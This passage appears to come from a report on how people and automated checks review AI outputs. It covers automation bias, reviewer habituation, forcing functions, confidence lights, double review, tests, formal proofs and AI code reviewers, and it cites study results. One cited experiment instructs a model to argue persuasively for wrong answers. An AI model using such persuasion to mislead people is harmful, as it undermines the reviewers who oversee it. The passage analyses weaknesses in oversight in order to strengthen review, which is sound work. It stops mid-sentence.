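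The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from automation bias, because both groups had advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need two more groups who received the same sound or flawed recommendations under the name of an experienced colleague. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points under either name, automation bias would explain none of the drop. If they lowered scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and 5 under the colleague's, automation bias would account for 9 points.

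A group with no AI advice would show whether the flawed advice made doctors perform worse than they would have unaided or only deprived them of the benefit of good advice. The control group's 84.9% includes whatever those doctors gained from good recommendations. If unaided doctors would have scored 73%, the flawed advice left its recipients about where they would have been without AI, but if unaided doctors would have scored 80%, it lowered their performance.

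### The same advice under two names

Gaube and colleagues had already made a similar comparison with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, with a short case history and diagnostic advice for each. Human experts had produced all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases.

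Wrong advice sharply reduced doctors' diagnostic accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI-generated, and the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not stop them from following it. When the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis every time.

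This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since much of the harm occurred whether or not the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. The AI label may still have had a smaller effect that the experiment missed, because each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and doctors may now regard AI differently. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study, used the same materials but only correct advice, and found that doctors were more accurate when the label named an AI.

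If wrong advice misleads people regardless of its source, warning reviewers about AI will achieve little, and junior colleagues' drafts need as careful a review as AI outputs. This uncertainty also makes trials of remedies harder to interpret. For example, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a nudge on 72 physicians. Such a remedy could work by reducing trust in AI or by making doctors think harder about any advice.

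### Help from an AI that is wrong

AI assistance could still be useful if people followed good suggestions and rejected bad ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 68.9% of questions correctly. The majority answer among people working without AI was correct for 49.9% of questions.

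The AI got 31.1% of the questions wrong. People alone were right on fewer than a third of those, or 8.9% of all questions, so they would have missed the other errors even if they had known exactly when to override the AI. The best method of choosing between the human and AI answers, based on how confident each was, raised accuracy to just 69.3%.

For questions on which the AI had low confidence, people then saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller increase could have been chance. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct, as anchoring would predict.

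On questions the AI got wrong, where review was most needed, the suggestions did not make people measurably worse, but they did not help much either. This comparison used only 122 questions, and the participants were not experts, so a qualified reviewer might do better.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a more extreme case. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an older model, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Depending on the student, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

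In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, they adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had been right four times, and still did so 61% of the time if it had been wrong four times. They would have chosen that answer about 40% of the time by chance, because the fifth question was one they had been unsure about.

Without feedback, an assistant's poor record made no clear difference to how often people followed its advice. Across the experiments, people who got no feedback followed a consistently right assistant 38% of the time and a consistently wrong one 48% of the time. With feedback, they followed the right one 67% of the time and the wrong one 21% of the time. Students could not easily judge the advice from the argument alone, because the assistant was about as persuasive when it argued for false answers as when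 it argued for true ones.

In another of the experiments, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The difference can't be attributed to automation bias alone, because the AI and human advisers made different arguments, and the AI may have argued better. The students were also not allowed to look anything up, while a reviewer can compare an AI's explanation with the source. A reviewer who only asks the AI to defend its output is in much the same position as the students.

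Feedback teaches people to distrust a bad assistant. But when the assistant is good, they also learn from feedback that it is rarely wrong, and the prevalence experiments suggest that they then miss more of its errors.

### Do reviewers become habituated?

Habituation is a fall in scrutiny after repeated exposure to outputs that mostly seemed fine. It can develop over months, so researchers have to follow the same reviewers for a long time to detect it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracks 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on public GitHub projects. It covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025.

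The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

These pooled figures give the most weight to the busiest reviewers. When every reviewer counts equally, the average approval rate rises less, from 30.5% in the first half of a person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

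The rise might also mean that the agents improved. Their developers updated them during 2025, and a careful reviewer should approve better code more often. *Habituation at the Gate* offers several kinds of evidence against this explanation, but none rules it out.

- **Size.** Pull requests did not become smaller, so reviewers were not simply getting easier work. But a change of the same size can contain fewer errors.
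- **Experience.** Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. If better agents were the only cause, the date should have mattered more. However, the two rise together, and with a median of 17 reviews per person it is hard to separate them. People who work with an agent for months may also learn to give it clearer tasks, which would improve the code.
- **Human-written code.** Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agent-written ones rose. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient in general. But better agents would produce the same pattern.
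- **Comments.** The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have inspected the code as closely as before. But fewer comments, like fewer logged defects, can mean either better outputs or weaker detection. Comments would fall by 22% if agents made 22% fewer mistakes, or if agents stayed the same and detection fell from 0.8 to 0.62.

Workload is a third possible cause, since reviewers with a growing backlog may approve more just to clear it. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so it does not mean that people read more slowly. The study found no significant link between waiting time and approval.

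*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) analysed the text of 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. The comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and measures of vocabulary, technical detail and constructive suggestions showed no steady decline. If reviewers had been putting in less effort, their comments might have become shorter or vaguer. They apparently wrote fewer comments of much the same kind. This could be because the code improved, or because reviewers read only part of each change and commented normally on that part.

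Individual reviewers' comments did change over time when measured with a language model that compares the meaning of texts, but in different directions for different people. These changes could reflect new subjects in the projects as much as reduced effort. They were also a poor warning sign. A classifier that used them to identify a reviewer's later comments scored 0.74 out of 1, while always guessing "later" scored 0.71.

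The follow-up confirms the rise in approvals but uses the same data, so it is not independent evidence. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* names defect rates after merging as the cleanest test, but the dataset does not include them. The share of merged changes that turn out to be defective would rise if reviewers had relaxed while agents stayed the same, and fall if agents had improved while reviewers stayed careful. So far, the studies show that reviewers approved more, but not that they missed a larger share of defects.

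### When accepting the output is reasonable

Agreement with an AI is not evidence of bias in itself. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 11.6% of questions:

- The AI is right and the reviewer wrong: 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8%
- The AI is wrong and the reviewer right: 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%

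The AI is therefore right in 84% of disagreements (9.8 / 11.6). A reviewer who has to choose immediately will be right most often by always siding with the AI. But then the review catches no errors, and the organisation could save money by dropping it.

A reviewer's disagreement with the AI is more useful as a reason to investigate. It raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 2% to about 16%. If a missed error costs $5,000, a second look that reliably settled the question would save about $780 on average, far more than the $50 cost of a review. This calculation works only if the reviewer judges the case without being influenced by the AI's answer. A reviewer anchored to that answer will disagree less often, including when the AI is wrong.

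Weaker reviewers have more reason to rely on the AI, but they may also be less able to tell when they shouldn't. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students gained most from an AI chatbot when their own work was weakest, but they did not reliably recognise whether its influence was helpful or harmful.

Checking less can also be rational when defects are rare and do little harm, as Deming's rule implies. The reviewer and the organisation may disagree about when this is the case, because the reviewer saves time while the organisation or its customers bear the consequences of missed defects. The reviewer's incentives can therefore make quick approval sensible even when it is a bad policy.

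*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. Reviewers with the same acceptance rate can differ greatly in how many defects they catch. Suppose two people each review 1,000 outputs, 20 of them defective, and each accepts 960. One rejects 18 defective outputs and 22 sound ones, while the other rejects 1 defective output and 39 sound ones. Both accept 96% of the outputs, but the first catches 90% of the defects and the second 5%. To tell them apart, a manager has to know which outputs were wrong, which is hardest to establish when the AI is better at the task than its reviewers.

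## Arranging the review so that judgement stays independent

The most direct way to get an independent opinion from a reviewer is to ask for it before showing the AI's answer.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. In medicine it might be a checklist or a pause before the diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on people working with AI advice.

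Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI help. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

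- They answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The results cover 199 people recruited online, each of whom tried two designs. This is how often they picked the right ingredient to remove:

| Design | When the AI was wrong | On all questions |
|---|---|---|
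| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy across all questions. Based on the averages, people in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. That gap could be chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Forcing could still be worthwhile for an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, because a reviewer who doubts a correct output can check it again, while a defect the reviewer misses will take effect.

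The three forcing designs did about equally well. The 30-second wait is the least demanding, and would take the team of six an hour a week in total for 120 outputs. But a reviewer can't form an opinion of a 600-line program in 30 seconds, as they could of a plate of food.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked them slightly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), though that difference was not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A manager who chooses review software based on reviewers' preferences may therefore choose the version that helps them least.

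The benefit also varied with personality. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

For a chest scan, the radiologist records a finding before opening the AI's. Sandia National Laboratories could follow the same order with ceramic weapon parts, for which it is introducing AI that highlights defects. According to Sandia's *AI's eyes to help with component inspections*, operators will double-check the highlights and catch any defect that the AI misses. They are more likely to catch these missed defects if they inspect the part before seeing the highlights.

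A reviewer can't write a 200-page safety report just to check one, but can spend five minutes writing down what the report should contain, such as the reactor's power and cooling systems. An analyst who had done this for the Idaho draft would have had a figure to compare with its 600 megawatts.

Those five minutes reduce coverage when reviewers are scarce. At 35 minutes per output, the team of six can review 102 of its 150 weekly outputs instead of 120, so coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.68. To catch as many defects as before, the team would have to raise its detection rate from 0.8 to 0.94. If reviewers relied on the AI so heavily that their detection rate was only 0.4, a rise to 0.47 would be enough. The step is therefore most useful where reviewers already tend to accept whatever they see, or where a missed defect would be especially harmful.

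### Warnings and confidence signals

Qazi's group, which ran the trial with 44 physicians, later tested a warning system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted.

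As a general warning, doctors in the trial's treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged across both sound and flawed recommendations. If the warnings made no difference to the three sound cases, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If they made doctors doubt good advice and lowered their scores by 5 points on each sound case, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 20. The overall score does not show how the warnings affected the sound cases, which matters because most advice in practice is sound.

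The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the general warning from that of the coloured light, because the treatment group received both. The light was probably more useful because it gave doctors new information about the particular case, while a benchmark score is the same for every answer. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a message that stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly improve on the explanation alone.

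A light takes seconds to read, but it may lead reviewers to check the outputs it marks green less carefully. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective and reviewers without a light catch 80% of them, missing 4. Now suppose a light marks 16 of the 20 red, and reviewers catch 95% of those but only 40% of the 4 marked green. They miss about 3, a small improvement. If the models behind the light tend to miss more of the same defects as the AI and mark only 10 of the 20 red, reviewers miss 6 or 7, more than they would without the light.

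The team can limit this risk by showing the light only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict. A green light then can't discourage the reviewer from checking the output, and a red light on an approved output prompts a second look.

### Explanations and supporting sources

Many AI tools supply reasons or sources with their answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support by asking 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third an explanation written by a language model.

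The share of wrong answers that each group caught follows from the reported rates of accuracy and acceptance:

| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

People with explanations worked fastest but missed most of the errors. Their overall accuracy, 81%, was not significantly lower than the 86% of people with the full article, because they accepted nearly all the right answers. At a defect rate of 2%, the explanation group would be right on 97% of answers and the full-article group on 90%, yet the explanation group would miss 12 of every 20 defects and the full-article group only 5. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a review tool.

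The experiment may overstate the harm from explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had instructed that model to justify the answer it was given, though its output sometimes included objections anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Professional reviewers might also have been less willing to accept a convenient explanation.

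Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance, partly because checking them takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. An explanation can improve that impression regardless of its content. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw explanations rated their trust in the answering AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who had the full article.

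An explanation can also replace the reviewer's own judgement. The three paragraphs left people to decide whether the answer was right, while the explanation usually included a verdict. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, which found that machines that gather information tend to help people, while machines that recommend decisions make people worse at noticing errors.

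Finally, an explanation may fail to draw attention to what is missing. In the meal experiment, the AI listed every ingredient it had recognised. When it was wrong, the list left out the main source of carbohydrate. Few people found the mistake, although they could have done so by comparing the list with the photograph.

A review tool should therefore show the relevant passages without a verdict and link to the whole source. Passages are enough for a simple fact such as a location. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and those with only three paragraphs fell in between. If reviewers need an explanation, it could give the case for and against the output. Irons and colleagues cite work in which such two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

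### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But suppose the second reviewer adopts the first one's verdict half the time. When the first reviewer misses a defect, the second then misses it every time they adopt the verdict and 20% of the time they don't, which is 60% overall. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%.

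Nuclear engineers have long faced this problem in human reliability analysis, where they estimate how often people in a plant will make errors and need to know whether a colleague will correct them. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out five levels of dependence between one action and the next. An analyst chooses a level based on how closely the two tasks are related and how near they are in place and time.

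Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five levels fit one formula. If k is the second person's error rate when working independently and a is the degree of dependence, then

chance of a second failure after a first = a + (1 − a) × k

With k = 0.2, two reviewers would perform like this:

| Dependence | a | Second reviewer also misses | Pair misses |
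|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 5% | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 14% | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The levels have a weak scientific basis. Yang and Park point out that the values of a never had a documented basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 16 trials or fewer, and every pair they list had at least one double failure, which pushes the estimates up. The students were also carrying out consecutive steps, not checking each other's work.

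The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a method that does not rely on fixed levels. The NRC (2025) defines dependency as the effect that one failed action has on later ones. Under its guidance, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action, for example by leaving less time for it. This approach suits the review of AI outputs, because a colleague's approval can make the second reviewer expect a sound output and search less, and a slow first review can leave the second reviewer an hour before the deadline.

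Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer keeps the two judgements independent. For example, a nurse who asks a colleague to confirm that a dose is 5 mg has already told the colleague what answer to expect. In an independent check, the colleague works out the dose from the prescription without seeing the nurse's figure, and then the two compare results.

Reviewers who cannot see each other's verdicts may still miss the same defects, because some defects are hard for everyone. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* warns that examining one thing twice is different from examining two unrelated things. Suppose that of 20 defects, reviewers miss 5% of the 16 easy ones and 80% of the 4 hard ones. Each reviewer misses 20% overall. Two reviewers who never communicate will both miss an average of 2.6 defects, or 13%, which is worse than the pair in which one copies the other's verdict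 half the time. The second reviewer should therefore work differently, for example by recalculating the result or tracing the data from its source.

### What repeated checks achieved at Sandia

See's experiment with weapon parts tested a quicker form of second review. Each inspector examined 100 foil tabs and rated their confidence in each decision. They then inspected 40 tabs about which an earlier inspector had felt only low or medium confidence. See found that inspecting a tab took about a minute, so rechecking 40 tabs adds 40% to the time needed for 100.

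This was not an effective way to improve accuracy, probably partly because it does not correct mistakes made with confidence. It is also likely that a tab that puzzles one inspector will often puzzle the next.

Even a second inspection of every part involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. If two inspectors with the error rates that See measured made independent errors, the outcome would depend on how the plant combined their verdicts:

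| Rule | Defective parts missed | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 15% | 35% |
| Reject if either inspector rejects | 2% | 58% |
| Reject only if both reject | 28% | 12% |

A plant can reduce this trade-off by changing how willing inspectors are to reject. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) modelled pairs of inspectors whose incentives were set optimally. Two inspectors did better than one, but the choice of rule for combining their verdicts changed performance by only 5% to 10%.

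Another Sandia experiment tested how well a second person catches mistakes by watching the work as it happens. Fosshage, in *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance*, asked 24 people to watch an assembler build two Lego models and report any mistakes, of which the assembler deliberately made up to 14. In total, the observers caught 208 of 333 mistakes, or 62%. They noticed nearly every case in which pieces were in the wrong arrangement, but only 31% of those in which a piece had the wrong markings. A short checklist had little effect. The observers were all new to quality assurance, so experts might do better, but the uneven results suggest that people who supervise an AI agent by watching it work may miss some kinds of mistakes far more often than others.

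Double review also takes twice as much reviewer time. If two people must each spend 30 minutes on every output, the team of six can cover only 60 of its 150 outputs. Even with fully independent reviewers, it would catch 38% of all defects (0.4 × 0.96). With one reviewer per output, the team could cover 120 outputs and catch 64%. An organisation short of reviewers should keep double review for the outputs where a missed defect would do the most damage.

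### Hours, breaks, rotation and feedback

Advice on how long reviewers should work comes largely from the inspection of physical objects. See and colleagues recommend no more than two hours of continuous visual inspection, the same limit Fagan set for software inspection meetings. See and colleagues also warn that inspectors miss defects when they have too little time per item and raise false alarms when they have too much.

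The team of six could follow the two-hour limit without losing review time, because each reviewer's 10 hours a week can be split into one two-hour session a day. If half the team reviews in the morning and half in the afternoon, urgent outputs also wait less. A ten-minute rest in the middle of every session would take up 5 hours of the team's time a week, enough for 10 reviews. At one weapons plant, See observed "working breaks", in which inspectors switch to other work instead of resting. Such breaks avoid most of this loss.

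Rotation can mean changing tasks during the day or changing who reviews a particular source of outputs. *Field Operators’ Visual Inspection Practices in the Operating Finnish Nuclear Power Plants* lists job rotation, enough time and few interruptions among the things that earlier research found to improve inspection. Evidence for changing reviewers comes from a seven-year review of US government inspections of medical device factories and later product recalls, reported in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017). Inspections worked well when the investigator was new to the plant, and the researchers concluded that more frequent rotation could reduce recalls.

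A new reviewer might likewise notice faults in an AI agent's work that a regular one has stopped looking for. The rise in approvals among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code makes this plausible, but it does not show that rotation would reverse the trend. Rotation would also reduce the team's capacity, by about 8% if each of the six reviewers changed to a new type of output every three months and needed 10 hours to learn it. Rotating one or two people at a time would reduce this loss and keep someone in place who knows the system's usual mistakes.

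Feedback has more direct support, because Jones and colleagues tested it with AI advice and found that it made students warier of a bad assistant. It is probably better to tell reviewers promptly about each confirmed miss and false alarm, and show them the passage they overlooked or misjudged, than to keep confirming their correct approvals, which could strengthen the prevalence effect.

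## Using tests, proofs and AI reviewers to reduce the human workload

Most ways of improving human review take up more reviewer time. A machine check can save time instead, provided that people know what a pass establishes and stop checking that part by hand. Four kinds of check are common:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected results on the inputs tried | Whether those results are right, and whether the inputs cover enough cases |
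| Static analysis | The tool found none of the faults it looks for | Every other kind of fault |
| Formal proof | A formal statement holds in every case it covers | Whether the statement expresses what people meant |
| AI review | A model found nothing wrong | Potentially everything, though defects are less likely |

### Tests and static analysis

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In the dosing example, the ten doses that the pharmacist worked out by hand make good tests. The agent can rerun them after every change without taking more of the pharmacist's time. They will expose the wrong order of steps and the "below 30" error, but they will expose the missing 48-hour rule only if one of them uses an old kidney test result.

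Random inputs are a poor substitute for well-chosen ones. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 69 versions of the same missile-defence program, and 48 of them passed a screening of 200 random tests. When they ran those 48 on a million random inputs, 21 failed at least once, most of them between 100 and 1,000 times. A program that fails 400 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

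Even tests that people have screened for quality can be too weak. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, examined 14,446 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems. Of these, 18.6% failed a stricter set of tests. Some of the failing fixes may be acceptable, because the stricter tests sometimes require more than the original problem report specified.

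Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool might look for a password stored in plain text, or for user input that reaches a database command unfiltered. In the dosing program, a programmer could label every weight with its unit, and a type checker would then reject any code that uses pounds where it needs kilograms. This would prevent the third defect everywhere in the program, even in cases nobody thought to test. But the type checker cannot check whether the dose is right for the drug.

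Ghanem points out that an AI reviewer may have learned to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. An analyser avoids this problem for the faults it covers because it applies fixed rules.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A formal proof can cover every possible input at once. Someone writes a claim in a precise formal language, and a proof checker verifies that each step of the proof follows from the rules. Many mathematicians use a checker called Lean.

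A result from October 2026 shows how much work this can save. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding an algorithm that is faster for large enough n. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the exponent as at most a constant times

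n × log log n / √(log n)

Because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), this exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is.

Mathematicians would normally have to check every line of such a proof before relying on the result. Lean did that for them, but they still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the right theorem. Eight days before the refutation appeared, Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) had explained, in connection with other OpenAI proofs, that bugs in Lean are less of a worry than mistakes in translating a theorem into Lean. Such a mistake could lead Lean to verify a different theorem from the intended one. For example, if the formal definition of running time failed to count some operations, a slow algorithm could qualify as fast.

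Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked the statement within a day of the announcement. He found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anyone who needs the stronger one has to rely on the written proof.

Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the new algorithm helps. With fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the algorithm tries every possibility, and no computer could store an input of that size or larger. The theorem is correct and important for theory, but it would not help a company speed up its scheduling software, and a proof checker cannot detect this limitation.

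People also want to understand a proof, not just know that it is correct. Computational Complexity reports that two computer scientists quickly posted simpler versions of the proof, and that OpenAI will work with three experts, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study it.

Writing a proof that Lean can check used to be a serious obstacle. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of proving that a computer can quickly carry out some simple operations on strings of bits. This step is so obvious that an earlier post on the same proof had not mentioned it, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. *Complexity and Lean* also gives an example of a result without a Lean proof, but OpenAI had released one before the post appeared. If AI does the translation, the main work left to people is checking the statement being proved.

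### Proofs about ordinary software

The same problem arises when AI writes both a program and the specification it must meet. Verus is a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Each function has a contract, which states what inputs the function accepts and what it guarantees about the result. Verus checks that the code meets the contract, but not whether the contract captures what the user wanted.

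*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written contract requires the result to be as short as the shortest list, but doesn't require it to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow [9]. The function may work correctly, but the proof would not stop a later version from returning [9].

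Wang and colleagues had language models write contracts for 762 programming tasks, then examined those that Verus had accepted. Only 42.3% passed all three further checks, which looked for empty contracts, tested the contracts on sample inputs and outputs, and compared them with reference contracts. The samples alone exposed problems in 23.6%, and Verus could prove only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to their references.

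The true share of good contracts is probably higher, because Verus can fail to find a proof even when two contracts are equivalent. Some of the reference contracts were also wrong. Wang and colleagues screened all 762 and picked out 61 for review, of which 36 had probable defects. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had failed to match it were equivalent to the repaired version.

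A reviewer of proved code can therefore read the contract instead, which is usually much shorter than the code. The reviewer can test the contract by inventing wrong results and checking whether it excludes them. In the dosing example, the pharmacist could check whether the contract permits a full dose for a patient whose kidney test is three days old. If it does, someone left out the 48-hour rule, and a proof would not have revealed the omission.

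### How many defects AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer is a language model that looks for faults in an output, often with tools for searching files and running code. It can examine things that nobody has specified formally, such as whether an argument makes sense. But its approval doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, so the reviewer's value depends on how often it is right.

For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, and asked AI agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. The rate was 47.7% with a model released about five months earlier.

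The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. These rates can be applied to the earlier example, in which human reviewers catch 16 of 20 defects:

| Reviewer | Defects missed out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.0 |
| AI alone | 4.7 |
| Both | 1.4 |

The AI reviewer is slightly worse than the human but would still catch almost two-thirds of the bugs the human misses. This estimate assumes the human reads as carefully with an AI reviewer as without one. The benchmark also leaves out bugs nobody has found, and it does not measure false alarms.

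Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company. Finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project, which a reviewer could not get from the changed lines. Agents also spent most of their time reading and seldom ran the code. The best one ran it in fewer than 10% of its steps.

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on defects that tests had missed. They took 90 AI-written fixes that had passed the SWE-bench tests, 55 of which they judged to be wrong, and had three Claude 5.5 models review them at low, medium and high effort. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% at low effort and 45% at high effort.

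An approval from such a reviewer is still some evidence that a fix is correct. In the project these fixes came from, the stricter tests reject about 17% of the fixes that pass the ordinary ones. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of correct fixes. If Opus at high effort has the same false alarm rate, accepting only the fixes it approves would lower the share of wrong fixes from 17% to about 9%. Each Opus review cost about 9 cents on average, so the check is well worth using, but most organisations would not release important code if one fix in eleven were wrong.

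The figure may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. In those cases, the reviewer may have been right to accept the fix.

AI reviewers also do well on work that has no tests. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

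The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the researchers limited it to five criticisms per paper while human reviewers made nearly nine on average, including minor ones. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. They often misunderstood the methods of a specialist field, lost track of material spread across several files, or exaggerated small problems. GPT-5.2 was already an older model by the end of 2026, so some of these weaknesses may be smaller in newer models.

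### Why checks miss the same defects

Multiplying the error rates of successive checks gives the right result only if the reviewer is as likely to miss the flaws that the AI actually makes as any others. In that case, if an AI makes a flawed change 10% of the time and an AI reviewer misses 40% of flaws, 4% of changes should be flawed and still pass.

Eckhardt and Lee developed a model of this problem for software written by people, and Ghanem applies it to AI systems that build and check software. The model starts from the fact that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard:

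| Tasks | Flawed | Flaws missed | Flawed and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 18% | 70% | 12.6% |
| Average | 10% | 40% | 6.4% |

The true escape rate is 6.4%, not 4%, because nine out of ten flaws occur in the hard tasks, where the reviewer is weakest. The reviewer misses 64% of the flaws that actually occur. In general,

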